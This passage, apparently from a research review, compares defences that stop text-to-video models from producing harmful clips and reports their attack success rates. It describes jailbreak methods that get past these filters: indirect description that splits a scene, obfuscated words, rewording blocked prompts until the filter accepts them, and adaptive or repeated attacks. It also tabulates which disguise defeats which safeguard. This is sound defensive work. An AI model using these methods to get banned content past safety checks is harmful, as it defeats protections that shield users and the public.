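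TrajShield then rewrites the prompt from that stage onwards. It keeps the men, the car park and the opening argument, but replaces the gestures and the blow with something similar but harmless, such as a shouting match in which the men never touch. If no stage exceeds the threshold, TrajShield sends the prompt to the video model unchanged.

This design preserves the opening only if the prediction is uncertain at first. If the language model predicted with near certainty from the start that the argument would end in a fight, the first stage would also have a high prospective risk, and TrajShield would rewrite the entire action.

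On the balloon service, the same method could catch the prompt about a clown who puts a limp piece of red rubber to his lips, because an inflated balloon is the obvious next step. The prompt that splits the rubber, the puffed cheeks and the taut string into separate scenes is harder to catch. The transition score is meant for such cases, but the language model still has to infer what the scenes imply together.

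### How much each defence removed

Zou and colleagues compared TrajShield with three simpler defences on 700 plain harmful prompts. The table shows the success rates.

| Defence | Pixverse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.00% | 70.29% | 90.71% |
| Keyword list | 62.34% | 58.71% | 82.43% |
| Toxicity classifier | 45.86% | 34.57% | 68.29% |
| Language-model rewriting | 31.29% | 42.18% | 51.57% |
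| TrajShield | 15.64% | 16.00% | 20.86% |

Human ratings again stayed close to the AI judge's. On Sora 2, the keyword list prevented 9% of the successes, the classifier 25%, ordinary rewriting 43% and TrajShield 77%. The keyword list did poorly even though nobody had disguised these prompts, so its words covered only a small part of what people can plainly ask for.

TrajShield may do better than ordinary rewriting partly because it checks each prompt more thoroughly, so its lead is not a reliable measure of how much harm comes from events that the prompt leaves out. These prompts were openly harmful, unlike the one about the car park. The improvement was also about the same for every kind of harm. Across all six services, the average success rate fell from 67% to 14% in the three temporal categories and from 71% to 19% in the other 11.

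Zou and colleagues also tested TrajShield on Kling with parts of it removed. Without the risk scores, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 60% for gore and from 18% to 70% for disturbing content. A single frame can usually show either kind of harm, so the scores evidently do more than detect escalation.

Removing the final rewriting stage made some results worse than having no defence. Sequential action attacks succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 28% on undefended Kling, and coherent context attacks succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 42%. A likely reason is that the first stage spells out events that the user only implied, which gives the video model a clearer description of the harm. A service that predicted these events well but rewrote prompts poorly could therefore become less safe.

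The toxicity classifier's results on Veo and Sora 2 are hard to reconcile. It prevented 250 successes on Veo, so it must have blocked at least about 250 prompts. If it blocked the same prompts on Sora 2, at most about 450 could have succeeded there, but 478 did. Chance differences between clips are unlikely to explain this. Zou and colleagues may instead have left blocked prompts out of their success rates, which could also explain their high undefended rate for Sora 2. If so, the comparison favours rewriters, which usually let a video through, over filters, which block prompts.

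Zou and colleagues tested TrajShield's effect on harmless requests with 300 descriptions of everyday activities. It barely changed how well videos from Pixverse and Sora 2 matched their prompts. On Veo, the similarity score fell from 0.717 to 0.701, about as much as with ordinary rewriting. Motion stayed as smooth as before on all three. These averages don't show how many harmless prompts TrajShield altered, and everyday activities are an easy test. A film-maker's request for a staged fight would be a harder one, on a service that allows such scenes.

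### What happens with disguised prompts

TrajShield also reduced success rates to between about 6% and 21% for plain prompts and for all four jailbreak methods in the study. One of these methods uses obfuscation and the other three use indirect description.

The results for indirect description are the most informative because the two temporal methods had succeeded more than 93% of the time on undefended Sora 2. When TrajShield rewrites a prompt, the video model no longer receives the wording that disguised the request. The defence therefore works if the language model identifies the described scene, however the user worded it.

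The evidence on obfuscation is weaker because nonsense strings often fail to produce banned content even without a safeguard. A string that means nothing to the language model might also get a low risk score and pass through unchanged.

The study didn't test paraphrase or role-play separately. Paraphrase should rarely work, because a capable language model should recognise "a crimson balloon" as easily as "a red balloon". It is less certain whether role-play would work, because TrajShield is designed to preserve the user's purpose, even if that purpose is made up.

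The choice of language model made little difference overall. With five models, TrajShield's average success rate on Kling ranged from 16.4% to 19.9%. But for gore it ranged from 16% to 42%, so a service still needs to test its chosen model on each kind of harm.

### Prompts that never state the harm

In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested the situation from the car park example. They used a video model that shows viewers each part of a clip as soon as it is ready, and a language model to filter the prompts.

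| Prompts | Blocked by the filter | Clips containing harm, without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim, harm stated | 97.9% | 78.1% |
| Harmful aim, harm never stated | 21.8% | 21.2% |
| Innocent requests on risky subjects | 20.8% | 23.8% |

The filter worked very well on prompts that stated the harm. When the harm was unstated, it blocked prompts with a harmful aim about as often as innocent prompts on risky subjects, so it was probably reacting to the subject. Both kinds of prompt also produced harmful videos at about the same rate, while ordinary harmless prompts did so only 2.7% of the time. A stricter filter would therefore block many innocent users along with those who meant harm.

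The researchers also had the filter's own language model reword the 366 requests it had blocked, with up to eight attempts at each. The filter then accepted 154 of them, or 42.1%. But the reworded requests produced an average of 14.9 harmful frames per 81-frame clip, compared with 46.3 for the full set of stated requests. As in other tests, disguising the prompts got more of them past the filter but removed much of the banned content from the videos.

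Checking the video worked better than checking the prompt. On the reworded requests, a model that examined each part of the clip as a sequence cut the average to 1.7 harmful frames, while an image checker that inspected 16 separate frames per second left 3.7. Rewording helped users less against these checkers because both examined what appeared on screen. However, the sequence checker removed almost none of the disturbing imagery that began at the start of a clip.

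### Combining rewriting with output detection

T2VShield, by Liang and colleagues, checks both the prompt and the video. A language model first explains what the prompt means and what the user may intend. It then lists the risky elements, rewrites them and checks the new version. T2VShield guides the rewriting with similar examples retrieved from a collection of 717 harmful and 143 harmless video descriptions.

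T2VShield checks each generated video as a whole, in segments of about 15 frames, and in segments of about five frames. The short segments help catch brief violations. An image classifier checks the frames, while a text classifier checks descriptions written by another model. If either classifier finds harm in any segment, T2VShield rejects the entire video.

Liang and colleagues compared it with other defences on 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, using two open video models.

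| Defence | CogVideoX | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 52.9% |
| Keyword list | 44.1% | 42.1% |
| Toxicity classifier | 54.5% | 52.9% |
| Splitting listed words with punctuation | 47.3% | 52.1% |
| Training the model to show a warning | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Training the model to forget harmful content | 0.1% | 45.2% |
| Image classifier on sampled frames | 54.9% | 43.8% |
| Classifier on a description of the video | 53.9% | 48.5% |
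| GPT-4o check of the finished video | 47.2% | 41.9% |
| T2VShield | 22.4% | 17.2% |

Another of their tables also gives 22.4% for T2VShield on Open-Sora, so the exact figure is uncertain. The toxicity classifier, the same one Zou and colleagues used, had almost no effect here. A defence's result in one study can therefore be a poor guide to its result in another.

The two training methods badly damaged CogVideoX, the model on which they seem perfect. Its harmless videos matched their prompts only about half as well, and a measure of their distance from real footage (lower is better) rose from 475 to 1,268 with one method and 1,470 with the other. A model that can't follow harmless prompts will also fail to follow harmful ones.

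The defence that splits listed words also shows how obfuscation works. It turns "balloon" into something like "b-a-l-l-o-o-n" so that the generator won't recognise it. This barely lowered the success rate on Open-Sora, so the model either recognised the altered words or got the content from the rest of the prompt. The rate fell on all three commercial services, including from 75.5% to 65.3% on Kling. If those services had relied mainly on matching exact words, splitting them should have let more prompts through.

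GPT-4o's weak result as an output checker is surprising because GPT-4o also judged which attacks succeeded. Its verdicts in the two roles should mostly match, yet as judge it still classed more than 40% of cases as harmful. The instructions or thresholds may have differed between the roles, but the mismatch makes this result poor evidence about how well GPT-4o can check videos.

Tests of T2VShield's individual parts suggest why simple rewriting falls short. When the language model LLaVA rewrote prompts using a basic instruction, 51.1% of attacks on Open-Sora still succeeded. Asking it to trace the risks step by step reduced this to 44.7%, adding the retrieved examples reduced it to 29.7%, and adding output detection reduced it to 22.4%. The examples made the largest difference, perhaps because they show a small model like LLaVA what the rules mean in practice.

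On commercial services, T2VShield reduced jailbreak success rates from 31.3% to 14.7% on Pika, from 28.7% to 14.2% on Luma and from 75.5% to 9.1% on Kling. It took about 17 seconds per video. Liang and colleagues measured the quality of harmless videos but not how many of them the output check rejected. The check rejects a whole clip if it flags one segment, so false alarms could add up.

Keyword lists did better on SafeWatch than on T2VSafetyBench, whose prompts tend to state the harm less openly. On CogVideoX, the list cut the attack success rate by 47% for SafeWatch and by 21% for T2VSafetyBench. This fits the expected weakness of keyword lists against indirect wording, though the two sets also cover different kinds of harm.

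### Reducing the influence of unsafe words

Some defences work inside the video model. As the model removes noise from a clip, it repeatedly calculates how much each word of the prompt should influence each part of the picture, a process called cross-attention. In *SafeCA*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared 128 jailbreak prompts with 128 ordinary ones and found that the two groups' attention patterns differed more as generation continued.

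SafeCA records the normal range of attention for ordinary prompts. If a word in a new prompt gets unusually high attention, SafeCA reduces its influence. For attention *a*, a normal mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the main calculation is:

*z* = (*a* − μ) / σ

*G* = exp(−0.7 × max(0, *z* − τ))

*G* is the share of the word's influence that remains. If *z* is 2 above the limit τ, *G* is about 0.25. Two other adjustments bring the overall pattern closer to normal.

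| Prompts | Closest type | No defence | SafeCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench | Mixed | 54.29% | 23.93% |
| SneakyPrompt | Obfuscation | 57.14% | 18.33% |
| DACA | Indirect description | 25.56% | 9.51% |

In these tests, SafeCA stopped 56% to 68% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it was not clearly weaker against either type. Without SafeCA, DACA's indirect descriptions succeeded less than half as often as the original benchmark prompts, probably because the rewording had again removed banned content.

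SafeCA works on indirect descriptions, in which no single word states the harm, because it detects unusual attention rather than particular words. That could also make it react to harmless prompts with an unusual style. SafeCA sets its limits so that about 15% of ordinary samples exceed them at any one point, and it checks 60 steps in each of 16 layers, so most harmless prompts probably trigger it at least once.

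The videos support this. With SafeCA, harmless clips scored only 0.34 for structural similarity to their undefended versions, where 1 means identical structure. Their overall meaning changed little, so they usually kept the same subject even when the details changed.

In the same study, attacks from T2VSafetyBench succeeded 29.73% of the time against T2VShield and 45.36% against a keyword list. SafeCA's main practical advantage is speed, as it adds about 0.1 seconds per video. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCA may miss complex prompts whose harmful meaning develops over a long sequence.

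### Removing the concept from the model

*VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of concept erasure that first looks for the words most responsible for a banned concept. It hides each word in turn and measures how far the prompt's vector moves away from the concept. In "A red balloon drifts over a fairground", hiding "balloon" would move the vector a long way. In the prompt about something round, shiny and tomato-coloured, hiding any one word might change little, so this step could miss the request. A second step steers the whole generation away from the concept and might still catch it.

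Other research on concept erasure points to the same weakness. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) notes that existing erasure methods for video can become less stable when a prompt is complex or combines several elements. *TEA* (2026), a study of image generators, reports that erasure methods that don't retrain the model remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

The refusal vector that Facchiano and colleagues developed acts on the model's internal activity instead of individual words. If *x* is that activity and *r* is a direction of length 1 that represents the banned concept, the corrected activity is:

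*x* − λ(*x* · *r*)*r*

When λ is 1, the correction removes all activity along *r* and leaves activity with no component in that direction unchanged. The researchers build this correction into the model's weights.

Across five categories on Open-Sora, the share of unsafe videos fell from 48.9% to 12.6%. It fell from 74.9% to 5.3% for gore but only from 73.0% to 33.0% for copyright, possibly in part because blood looks similar across clips while every logo is different. Removing several concepts at once can also reduce quality. With five vectors, the distance from real footage for sequential action prompts rose from 221 to 579.

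Facchiano and colleagues then attacked the edited model with an automated prompt search, using 100 pornography prompts. The share of unsafe frames rose from 0% to 4%, but they had chosen only prompts that the defence already suppressed completely, which excluded its known failures. The test also covered only one category and one form of obfuscation.

A share of unsafe frames can also be misleading, because it doesn't show how many clips contain them. If each of the 100 clips had 128 frames, as in the main tests, 4% would be 512 frames. Those could fill four clips completely or be spread across all 100, at about five frames each. If one unsafe frame is enough for a clip to break the rules, anywhere from 4% to 100% of the clips could have broken them.

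### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs prompts around it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, adopts the principle that a defence should still work against such an attacker.

None of the published tests of TrajShield, T2VShield or SafeCA used prompts designed to defeat the defence being tested. The T2VShield study explicitly assumes that attackers don't know how the filters work. The attack on the refusal vector comes closer to such a test, but Facchiano and colleagues don't specify whether the search ran on the edited model or the original.

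The streaming experiment suggests how much adapting prompts to a safeguard could matter. Cao and colleagues reworded blocked requests and kept only the versions that their language-model filter accepted, which got 42.1% of the requests through. The output checkers did better, but nobody had adapted the prompts to them. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of encoded prompts for models that read text and images, an attack designed around a defence was 5.4 times as strong as one that wasn't.

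The attack success rates of 16% to 21% against TrajShield were measured on existing prompts. Determined users might succeed more often by finding descriptions that its language model predicts will end harmlessly but that the video model gives a harmful ending. Users can also try again without adapting their prompts. If tries were independent, a success rate of 20.86% per try would mean a 61% chance of at least one success in four tries.

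### Which safeguard stops which type

The table combines these experiments with the earlier tests. An asterisk marks a judgment inferred from how the safeguard works rather than from a direct test of that type. The percentages come from particular tests, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking.

| Safeguard | Paraphrase | Indirect description | Role-play | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Weak* | Weak: blocked 4% of mostly euphemistic prompts | Strong if the banned word remains* | Weak: blocked 13% of prompts with nonsense words |
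| Language-model filter on the prompt | Moderate* | Weak: blocked 22% when prompts never stated the harm | Uncertain, because a false purpose may sway it* | Varies: from 13% to 99% caught, depending on the filter and prompts |
| TrajShield | Strong* | Strong: about 6–21% still succeeded | Moderate, because it tries to keep the user's purpose* | Strong, though many nonsense strings fail anyway |
| T2VShield | Strong* | Moderate* | Moderate* | Moderate* |
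| SafeCA | Moderate* | Moderate: success fell from 26% to 10% | Moderate* | Moderate: success fell from 57% to 18% |
| Refusal vector | Moderate* | Moderate if the description activates the concept, otherwise weak* | Strong, because a stated purpose doesn't remove the concept* | Strong in one narrow test: 4% of frames unsafe |
| Output checker on separate frames | Depends on its accuracy, not the wording* | Moderate for visible harm, weak for harm spread across frames | Depends on its accuracy, not the stated purpose* | Depends on its accuracy, not the spelling* |
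| Output checker on frames in sequence | Strong* | Strong in one test: harmful frames fell from 14.9 to 1.7 per clip | Strong for visible harm* | Strong* |
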